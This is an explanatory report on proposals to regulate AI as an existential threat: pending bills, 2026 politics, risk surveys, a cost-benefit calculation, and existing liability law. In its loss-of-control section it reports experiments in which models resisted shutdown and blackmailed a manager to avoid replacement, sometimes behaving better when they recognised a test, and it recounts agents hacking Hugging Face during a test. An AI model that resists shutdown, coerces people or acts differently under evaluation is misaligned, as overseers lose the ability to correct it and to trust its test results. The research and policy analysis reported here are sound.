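# Regulating AI as an existential threat: whether it would reverse AI development, and whether existing law is enough

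## The dispute over AI rules and the terms it turns on

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) for many reasons, from privacy and fraud to the electricity that data centres use. One part of the debate is about whether advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. Some researchers, lawmakers and company heads believe it could, and want rules that would slow, stop or redirect its development. Others answer that AI does harm only through the people and companies that build and use it. They argue that criminal, tort and consumer law already bind them, so enforcing that law would deal with the danger.

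The camps disagree on two questions: whether the risk justifies rules that would change the current direction of AI development, and whether enforcing existing law on people and companies would address the same risk. An answer to one doesn't settle the other. Someone may think the danger is grave and still trust the courts with it, if the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful enough. It is also possible to think the danger is remote but not covered by existing law, since most of that law applies after an injury and extinction would leave nobody to sue.

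Bills in Congress reflect each line of thought. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a proposed ban on superintelligent AI alongside two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let victims sue over hacking by AI systems. The sponsors of those two bills presumably doubt that existing law gives victims a good enough claim, although legislators also write statutes to settle points that courts might have decided the same way.

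### Terms

*Existential risk* means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. An AI-assisted attack that killed a hundred thousand people would be a catastrophe and would still fall short of it. Congress mostly works with the lower bar. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on the most advanced models, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's work if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

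AI might do harm on that scale in two main ways. *Misuse* is a person deliberately using an AI system to do harm. *Loss of control* is an AI system acting against its developers' or users' wishes in ways they cannot stop. Prosecutors know how to handle misuse because somebody intended the harm. After a loss of control, there may be nobody who intended the harm, only a company that was more or less careful. Much of the argument about existing law is about what a court can do with that company.

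A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the set changes with every major release. Legislators need something they can measure, so several use a *compute threshold*: an amount of training computation, counted in operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies.

*Artificial superintelligence* is AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, but each bill defines it differently. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their ban in September 2026, they described systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's own criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. A system could speed up research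 and break into networks while doing worse than people at most other things. Depending on how many criteria a system has to meet, the ban might apply much earlier than its title suggests.

The remaining terms are legal. An *advance rule* is a duty that applies before any harm, such as a test, audit, licence or ban. *Liability* is legal responsibility for harm, enforced after the harm occurs. It also influences a company's conduct beforehand, to the extent that the company expects to pay. Some defendants are *judgment-proof*, meaning that they cannot pay the full damages a court could award, so liability deters them too little. An *injunction* is a court order to do something or stop doing it, which a judge can sometimes grant before the harm happens. *Pre-emption* occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. A weak federal statute with strong pre-emption can leave developers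 with fewer duties than they had before Congress acted.

### The present direction and how a rule might change it

The *direction of development* is what leading developers now pursue: larger training runs, more general systems, more autonomy, and AI that does AI research.

Scale is the easiest of these terms to put a number on. The FRONTIER Act and a Utah bill that failed in 2026 both start at 10²⁶ operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers bought from 2023 onwards, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so a training run at the threshold would occupy some 29,000 chips for 100 days. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, covers systems that cost over $100 million to train at US cloud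 prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The two tests pick out similar training runs at those prices, but they will diverge as chips improve, because runs of 10²⁶ operations will get cheaper while the $100 million threshold stays fixed.

There is no agreed way to measure how general an AI system is. Developers sell the same model for drafting, programming, research and customer service, and revenue is an indirect measure of how widely it is used across such tasks. The Kill Switch Act would cover a system offered to others only if its operator had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so the bill's sponsors evidently expect some systems to earn that much.

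On autonomy, lawmakers most often cite the July 2026 break-in, in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks without constant human supervision) hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during an internal OpenAI test. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI said that the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", so hacking was part of what the agents had been asked to do. WLRN reports that the sponsors of another House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, still cite the case as an example of AI systems launching cyberattacks without humans noticing or intervening.

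Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this "is starting to happen across the industry". He sees this work up close and also has a commercial interest in how people view it.

A proposed rule can leave this direction unchanged, put conditions on it, or reverse it by forbidding what developers now do or plan. The table classifies five bills this way, based on descriptions from Crowell & Moring and Broadband Breakfast.

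| Bill | What it would do | Effect on the direction of development |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley, Murphy) | Make operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking incidents | Leaves it alone, except through cost |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Require audits, safety assessments and incident reports; allow emergency suspension | Puts conditions on it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Require companies to keep the ability to shut systems down; allow federal shutdown orders | Puts conditions on it |
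| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna; planned) | Prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal guardrails exist | Reverses part of it for a time |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Ban superintelligence; pause advanced development until a federal agency exists | Reverses it |

Some rules are hard to sort this way. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act is a condition until the secretary uses it against a company, when it becomes a reversal for that company. An audit standard that no developer could meet would work as a ban. Liability forbids nothing, but a company that expects ruinous damages may drop a project. The classification depends on a rule's effect on developers' present work and plans, rather than on its title. It does not settle whether the rule is good, since a reversal might be right if the risk is large enough, and a mild condition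 might be a waste of time.

### From open letters to an election

Public calls to control AI have become more demanding since 2015. In January of that year, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter that asked for research on AI's effects on society and on how to keep it under human control, but not for limits on anyone's work. In March 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published another letter. It asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on.

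On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics objected that signatories were still funding the research they warned about, that talk of extinction made their products sound more powerful than they were, and that it drew attention away from harms already happening. The statement proposes no rules, which helps explain why people who disagree about rules could sign it.

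The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Both this prohibition and the pause proposed in 2023 would count as reversals, though the pause would last for a fixed term and the prohibition until its conditions were met.

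In 2026 legislators took up the argument. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had signed the 2023 statement, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could "kill us all in a decade". On 12 September Amodei published his essay urging a slower pace, and WLRN reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk, the founder of xAI, agreed with him. The Sanders–Casar bill also appeared that month, as did a private member's bill with a similar aim from the British MP Alex Sobel.

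President Donald Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The executives' call for such regulation could be a reason to suspect their motives or a reason to listen to them, since people rarely argue against their own interest.

In the midterm elections of 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

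### The position in early December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Binding rules for frontier developers come from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act, which began to impose duties on providers of general-purpose models in August 2025. Both laws put conditions on development without forbidding larger training runs.

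Other states have found it harder to pass AI rules. Utah's bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee passed it unanimously. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the bill's author, the Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back. The elections may help such efforts, because Democrats gained six governorships and took full control of six more state governments.

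The main dispute in Congress over the FRONTIER Act is about pre-emption of state law. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the core of what Utah tried to do. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, said that companies need one national standard and that conflicting state rules weigh most on small firms. Responding to an earlier proposal to freeze state rules for three years, Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, now wants a version that displaces only weaker state laws. She would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, and may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and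 colleagues. Obernolte hopes to get a bill from the summer through the House before the new Congress sits on 3 January, according to the Russian business daily Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed in the same weeks, but it is still in committee.

The measures closest to becoming law have other purposes. An energy permitting bill awaits Trump's signature, according to WFTV's *House passes bill to compel the release of more Epstein records*. Supporters say it would let big energy projects start sooner and make data centres pay for the power they use. It may well speed the building of computing capacity. Members also hope to attach limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs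 an AI safety advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of these measures pass as high as 65%. That is one campaigner's guess, but House leaders of both parties have backed the idea.

From January, Democrats will set the agenda but cannot legislate alone. Their 56 senators are four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and in both chambers they are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Some Republicans may vote with them. Ted Cruz, the outgoing chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, told reporters he hopes for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Democrats have not yet agreed on whether a special committee should handle the subject, and some incoming chairs are lobbying to keep it in their own committees.

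It is uncertain how much of a mandate the voters gave them. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Others say the same question was about AI *and* data centres, which makes the 56% total hard to interpret. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), data centres were likewise a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue. The economy and the cost of living also mattered a lot to voters, and CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump. An investment analyst in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* thought it looked more like a referendum on AI, but the CBS account is better evidence because it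 is based on interviews with thousands of voters.

Support for regulation in general is clearer. In September, 71% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that well-funded groups that favour faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. None of these figures measures belief in existential risk. Many of the complaints behind the vote concerned power bills and jobs, and 76% of respondents to the NBC poll would oppose a new data centre in their own community.

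Such complaints could still change the direction of development. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has promised a moratorium on building data centres in the state, which accounts for about a quarter of the US capacity due by 2030. If she succeeds, the moratorium may limit the scale of training more than most of the safety bills in Congress would, unless developers build in other states.

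## Deciding whether the threat is strong enough to act on

Voters' anger at data centres is not evidence of how large the existential risk from AI is. Three separate arguments hold that the risk is real, and a rule that addresses the danger described in one may do little about the others. For example, tighter controls on dangerous biological materials would hinder a terrorist who has a capable chatbot, but would do nothing about companies that hand over their decisions to software because their competitors have.

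### Misuse

In the argument from misuse, a frontier model gives people skills they would otherwise lack. Someone who wants to kill on a vast scale gets past the model's safeguards and uses its help to build a working weapon. The weapon then kills nearly everyone, or so many that humanity never recovers.

The evidence is strongest for the claim about skills. AI has already helped scientists design new viruses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio, notes that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025. The developers' tests could not rule out that these models would meaningfully help novices make weapons, but did not show that they would.

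Turning an AI's help into a weapon is harder than getting that help. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained chemists, wanted to cause mass death, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, compares the task to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece brings down the whole model. AI might supply some of the missing instructions, but someone would still have to do the laboratory work.

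The last step, from a terrible attack to the end of humanity, is conjecture. No epidemic on record has come close to killing everyone. Expert studies that find high odds of catastrophe usually count events far smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered over several rounds and could revise their views. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continues as usual. The study's examples of such an outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. The study is a reason to prepare for disasters, but it is little evidence about the risk of extinction.

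### Loss of control

The argument about loss of control is longer, and each step depends on the one before:

1. Developers build AI systems that exceed people at most cognitive work and can act on their own.
2. Nobody can reliably give such a system the goals its makers intend, or check which goals it has.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so the system tends to acquire resources and avoid shutdown.
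4. It succeeds, although people try to stop it.
5. People die out or permanently lose their say over the future.

The argument that AI is an existential threat does not depend on AI being malicious. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who both argue that people occupy and depend on resources that an AI system could use for something else.

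AI systems have become more capable, but expert forecasts of when they will overtake people vary with the question asked. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that respondents in December 2024 saw an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two milestones sound nearly the same, and the survey's organisers say the reason for the 56-year gap is unclear.

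Experiments provide good evidence that developers cannot fully control what models do. For *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about loss of control, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The models had simple tasks to finish and learned that their computer would shut down before they were done. Some interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told to allow it. Rates varied widely between models and with the wording of the instructions. Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, reran a version in which the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the task, and the interference stopped. They attributed the original behaviour to conflicting orders rather than a drive for self-preservation. Their finding is reassuring about the models' motives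 but less so about control, because people often give conflicting orders.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed sixteen models from several developers in a fictional company, where they had access to email and faced replacement. Many tried to blackmail a manager, and telling them not to made this less common but did not stop it. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. If models behave better when they recognise a test, regulators should be wary of relying on test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

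The evidence supports only the claim that models sometimes pursue an assigned task by means their developers have forbidden. Neither experiment shows a model gathering power for long-term ends. The July break-in at Hugging Face did real damage, but it began with an instruction to hack.

No experiment shows that an AI system could hold out against people determined to stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also recorded wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is. The report appeared in February, several model generations ago by the industry's standards. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher,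 saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His view deserves some weight, although it is his judgement and not a measurement of the risk.

The final step, permanent disempowerment or death for everyone, draws the sharpest criticism. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety worker who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls everyone's death the most likely outcome. When pressed on how it would happen, he suggested that a self-improving system might make new life forms in an automated laboratory. Khlaaf's objection is fair for scenarios like this, but less so for the earlier steps, which researchers have begun to test.

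### Gradual displacement of human decision-making

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how AI could become an existential threat without an attacker or an AI that rebels. AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people in work and in decisions, and firms and governments that adopt it outcompete those that hold back. Institutions currently serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and they become less responsive as that need fades. Eventually people lack the influence to reverse the change.

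People already delegate decisions to AI. David Krueger, a co-author of the paper, told the Los Angeles Times that these include decisions about whom to kill in war. There is indirect evidence that governments are more responsive to their citizens when they need them. Some political scientists find that governments that live off oil revenue answer less to their citizens than those that depend on taxes, though others dispute it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will turn authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expected roughly no change.

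The claim that this shift of power would be permanent is conjecture. People would still vote and own companies, and legislatures have long reserved some work for licensed humans. Past shifts of power to bureaucracies and markets provoked reforms. The paper's answer would be that reformers had leverage because the economy needed them, and that this time it might not. Nobody can test that today. If the argument is right, it weakens the case for relying on existing law, because each step may be lawful and cause no injury that a court would recognise.

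### How likely researchers think it is

AI Impacts ran its latest survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The organisers emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. They received 2,052 responses (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The main question was how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Portfolio reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

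The question fits the definition of existential risk used here, but it does not specify a date, which of the three routes is involved, or what governments do in the meantime. Someone who expects a slide into irrelevance over two centuries can give the same answer as someone who expects everyone to die by 2035.

The median has doubled since the previous survey. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered the same question in 2023, with a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. Answers differed with the wording then too. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who ran that survey, asked other respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment through a failure to control AI, and got a median of 10%. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than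 the broader one, so either naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine or the two groups differed by chance.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics say the framing of the questions encouraged alarming answers. Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that several versions of the question produced similar medians. The medians ranged from 5% to 10%, so her claim depends on whether a twofold difference counts as similar.

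The low response rate is a bigger problem. People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the venues surveyed. The direction of the overall bias is unclear. In the extreme case where everyone who did not answer thought the risk was below 10%, only about 4% of those invited would put it at 10% or more.

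The choice of respondents can shift the result further than the wording does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question from an audience at Harvard that had come to hear about the subject. Individual experts differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists. It warns that the people on the list do not all mean the same thing by "doom".

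Recent estimates by company researchers show the same difficulty. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction at over 10% within a decade. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher figures, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Irving puts the chance at about 50% but gives no date. Williams reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving gave his figure in a series of interviews that Palisade published. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade concedes that its interviewees are unrepresentative, because it recruited through its own contacts and safety teams are over-represented.

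In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts a more precise question: how likely is AI to directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period? The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI remains only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by that year. These experts evidently think the danger depends a good deal on the speed of progress, which many of the proposed rules aim to change. The institute still did not ask what any particular rule would achieve, and deaths on that scale would fall short of an existential catastrophe.

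The figure of 10% recurs in estimates of the risk from AI, but this may not reflect independent agreement. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, asked by the BBC about a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, called it "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. Kauk got a median of 10% from 241 language models, whose answers were far closer together than those of human experts. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys or experts, and Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgements. Officials who ask a chatbot for the odds may therefore get an answer that repeats old surveys without showing how much the experts disagreed. Ten per cent is also a round number that people choose when they mean that something is unlikely but worth worrying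 about.

High estimates of the risk do not necessarily mean support for slowing down. In the 2024 survey, 34% of researchers preferred faster progress over the next five years, 34% preferred slower progress, and 29% preferred the current pace. A larger share, 72%, wanted more safety research.

### The objection that the numbers are too unreliable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A probability can come from past frequencies, as when an insurer estimates the risk of a car accident, or from a well-tested model, as when astronomers calculate an asteroid's path. Human extinction by AI has no past cases and no such model, so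 estimates of its probability rest on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on that judgement gives it false authority.

Forecasters can sometimes earn trust through a track record, but this works poorly for rare events. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 0.03% a year and another at 0.14%. The first expects a disaster about once in 3,300 years and the second about once in 700, so a decade without one is almost no evidence of who is right. Forecasters who are good at predicting elections or benchmark scores may not be good at predicting rare disasters either.

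They also argue that, to be legitimate, a state that restricts what people may build must give them reasons they could accept, and that a contested guess is a poor reason. They recommend policies that would help on balance even if the existential risk were negligible. *red teaming existential risk from ai* would go further and dismiss low-confidence long-range forecasts altogether, partly because attention to them distracts from harms people can observe today.

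Their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), describes a different future. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect large effects. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the products companies build with them and the adoption of those products. They think adoption will take decades, because organisations change slowly and because law and liability hold back risky uses. They argue that people can keep control in the meantime through audits, monitoring, limited permissions and fail-safes, without first solving the problem of giving AI the right goals. They would put much of the defence against misuse outside the model, for example in better cybersecurity. They favour *resilience*, the capacity to absorb and recover from shocks, over restrictions on who may develop AI, which they think would concentrate power in a few companies and create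 single points of failure.

This picture is most persuasive about hospitals, courts and power grids, where adoption faces real obstacles. It is less persuasive about AI companies, which can deploy a new model internally the day it is ready. The loss-of-control argument is largely about AI that does AI research inside those companies. The essay also relies on institutions that may not do their part. Fail-safes and limited permissions protect people only if developers use them, and the dispute over advance rules is partly about whether developers will do so voluntarily.

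### Acting without a reliable number

Unreliable estimates do not show that the risk is low. Aryeh Englander, a reader of the newsletter when it was called AI Snake Oil, argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, the newsletter's authors cannot be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make matters worse. He accepted that this does not show restrictions are justified either.

Doing nothing is also a choice, and it is sensible only if the risk is below some level, whether or not the government states that level. Governments spent heavily for decades on preventing nuclear war without agreeing on how likely it was. However, they had two bombed cities as evidence of what the weapons could do, and there is no equivalent for AI.

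A stronger reply is that extinction is irreversible, whereas a government that restricts AI can lift the restriction if the danger turns out to be imaginary, and recover much of the lost ground. It therefore makes sense to accept some loss to keep the choice open while researchers learn more. This argument best supports temporary rules that produce information. It is less convincing for a ban with no end date, and delay can also do irreversible harm, for example to patients who die before AI helps to find a cure. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledge that by the time there is concrete evidence, it may be too late.

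### A break-even calculation

Even without an agreed probability, regulators can ask how much a rule would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. US agencies value safety rules using the *value of a statistical life*, about $13 million, or slightly more in some agencies' latest updates. Economists infer it from the money people accept for taking small risks, such as the extra pay in dangerous jobs. If people will each pay $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 of them together will pay $13 million to prevent one expected death.

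About 340 million people live in the United States. A catastrophe that killed all of them would therefore cost

340 million × $13 million ≈ $4.4 quadrillion.

Suppose that a rule lowers US output by 2%. With a GDP of about $30 trillion, it costs $600 billion a year. It pays for itself if it cuts the yearly probability of the catastrophe by at least

$600 billion ÷ $4.4 quadrillion ≈ 0.014 percentage points,

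or about 1 in 7,400.

The same calculation can be done per person, which makes the quadrillions look less absurd. The rule costs each American about $1,765 a year and reduces each person's yearly chance of death by 1 in 7,400. People trade money for safety at roughly that rate when they choose jobs or cars.

Whether the rule can reduce the risk that much depends on how large the risk is. The table converts each of five estimates into a constant yearly risk, using an assumed period of 100 years for the two that have no date.

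| Estimate | Yearly risk | Share of the risk the rule must remove |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun: under 0.01%, no date | under 0.0001% | Cannot pay |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow AI progress: 2% by 2100 | 0.027% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, median: 10%, no date | 0.11% | 13% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid AI progress: 10% by 2100 | 0.14% | 10% |
| Hubinger: 10% within a decade | 1.1% | about 1% |

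Hubinger's estimate implies that almost any rule that does some good is worth 2% of GDP, while LeCun's implies that even a perfect rule would be worth less than $5 billion a year. A reader who agrees with the law professor John McGinnis that the danger is neither imminent nor probable will end up near the top of the table.

The severity of the catastrophe matters as much. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about events that kill more than 10% of people, while the table assumes that everyone in the country dies. If exactly 10% of Americans died, the loss would be a tenth as large, and the rule would have to cut the yearly risk by 0.14 percentage points to break even. With rapid progress, that would mean removing about 96% of the risk. With slow progress, even removing all of the risk would not justify the rule's cost. Counting deaths abroad or the loss of future generations, which the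 official value of a life does not cover, would make the rule easier to justify.

The estimate of the risk also depends on which average is used. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the risk is 1% but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 50%. Their median is 1% and their mean is 5.9%. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that when several uncertain steps are multiplied together, a few pessimistic combinations dominate the mean. He estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 1.6%. A cost-benefit calculation should still use the mean, because the rule is worth having only if the danger is real. The result then depends most on the most alarming guesses, which are also the hardest to check.

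Critics call such calculations empty largely for this reason. If the loss is put at $4.4 quadrillion, anyone who persuades others that the yearly risk is 0.014% can justify spending up to $600 billion a year to remove it. The same reasoning would apply to an alien invasion, which Narayanan and Kapoor use as an example of a danger that governments sensibly neglect. The calculation also requires an estimate of how much a rule would change the risk, but the surveys cover only the level of risk. Nobody has measured that change for any rule, and if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about restrictions on development, some rules may increase the risk.

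The calculation is more useful for comparing rules of different cost. An audit requirement that cost $1 billion a year would have to reduce the yearly risk by only about 1 in 4.4 million to justify its cost. Most of the estimates in the table are high enough to allow a reduction of that size, so the argument over a cheap rule is about whether it works at all. Justifying a rule that costs 2% of GDP requires both evidence that it works and a fairly high estimate of the danger, and researchers' estimates differ by several orders of magnitude.

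## Finding which existing laws reach AI developers and users

Enforcing existing laws would be the cheapest response to AI risk. It needs no new agency and puts no new duties on developers, so by the break-even reasoning it is worth pursuing on almost any estimate of the danger, provided that it reduces the danger at all. The dispute is over whether it is enough.

The argument that existing law is enough starts from how AI systems come to do harm. A model does nothing until people train it, give it tools and network access, release it or set it a task. Those people usually work for a company that has money, keeps records and can be sued. General law already applies to their decisions, whatever technology they use. Someone who kills people by poisoning a reservoir is guilty of murder whether the recipe came from a library or a chatbot. A company that carelessly lets a dangerous chemical or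 program escape owes compensation for the harm.

Someone can accept this reasoning and still believe that a company could lose control of an AI system. The company chose to build the system and run it with the safeguards it had, so a court can treat the loss of control as the company's failure to take care. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, add that talk of autonomous agents makes software a scapegoat and draws attention away from the people and companies responsible for it.

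People who argue that existing law is enough mean general law, which legislators mostly wrote without AI in mind. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is now existing law too, but they dispute the need for advance rules like it.

### Enforcing existing law in place of new rules

Trump took this position on 19 September 2026. According to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force," says he won't allow slowdown*, he wrote on Truth Social that his administration would be "looking for BAD" in AI and could do so "with our already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System". Outlook India's *Trump Announces AI Force, Says He Will Soon Name An 'AI Czar'* took him to mean that the government needs no new controls. Trump also announced an "AI Force" for this purpose, but RedState's *Trump Unveils ‘AI Force,’ Rightly Slams 'Radical Left Dumocrat' Hoaxes* (2026) noted that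 he had not said what form it would take or whom it would report to.

His administration has not consistently held this position. In its March 2026 policy framework, it preferred existing agencies to a new AI regulator. By May, officials were considering a rule requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing some frontier models, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The administration also wants to keep only some existing laws. A December 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws, and the Justice Department set up a task force to act against them.

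The writer Michael Lind (2026) argues in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* that existing laws, "with modifications", are adequate for any threat from AI. He rejects both industry self-regulation and a comprehensive AI statute because both treat AI as a single technology. He sees AI as a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, national security and other fields, and thinks the law should address each use separately.

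That approach suits a diagnostic program, which a medical regulator can judge by medical standards. It is harder to apply to a frontier model that is still in training or that only its developer uses, because such a model does not yet belong to any sector. Much also depends on how large a modification Lind would accept, since a duty to test frontier models could be called a modification.

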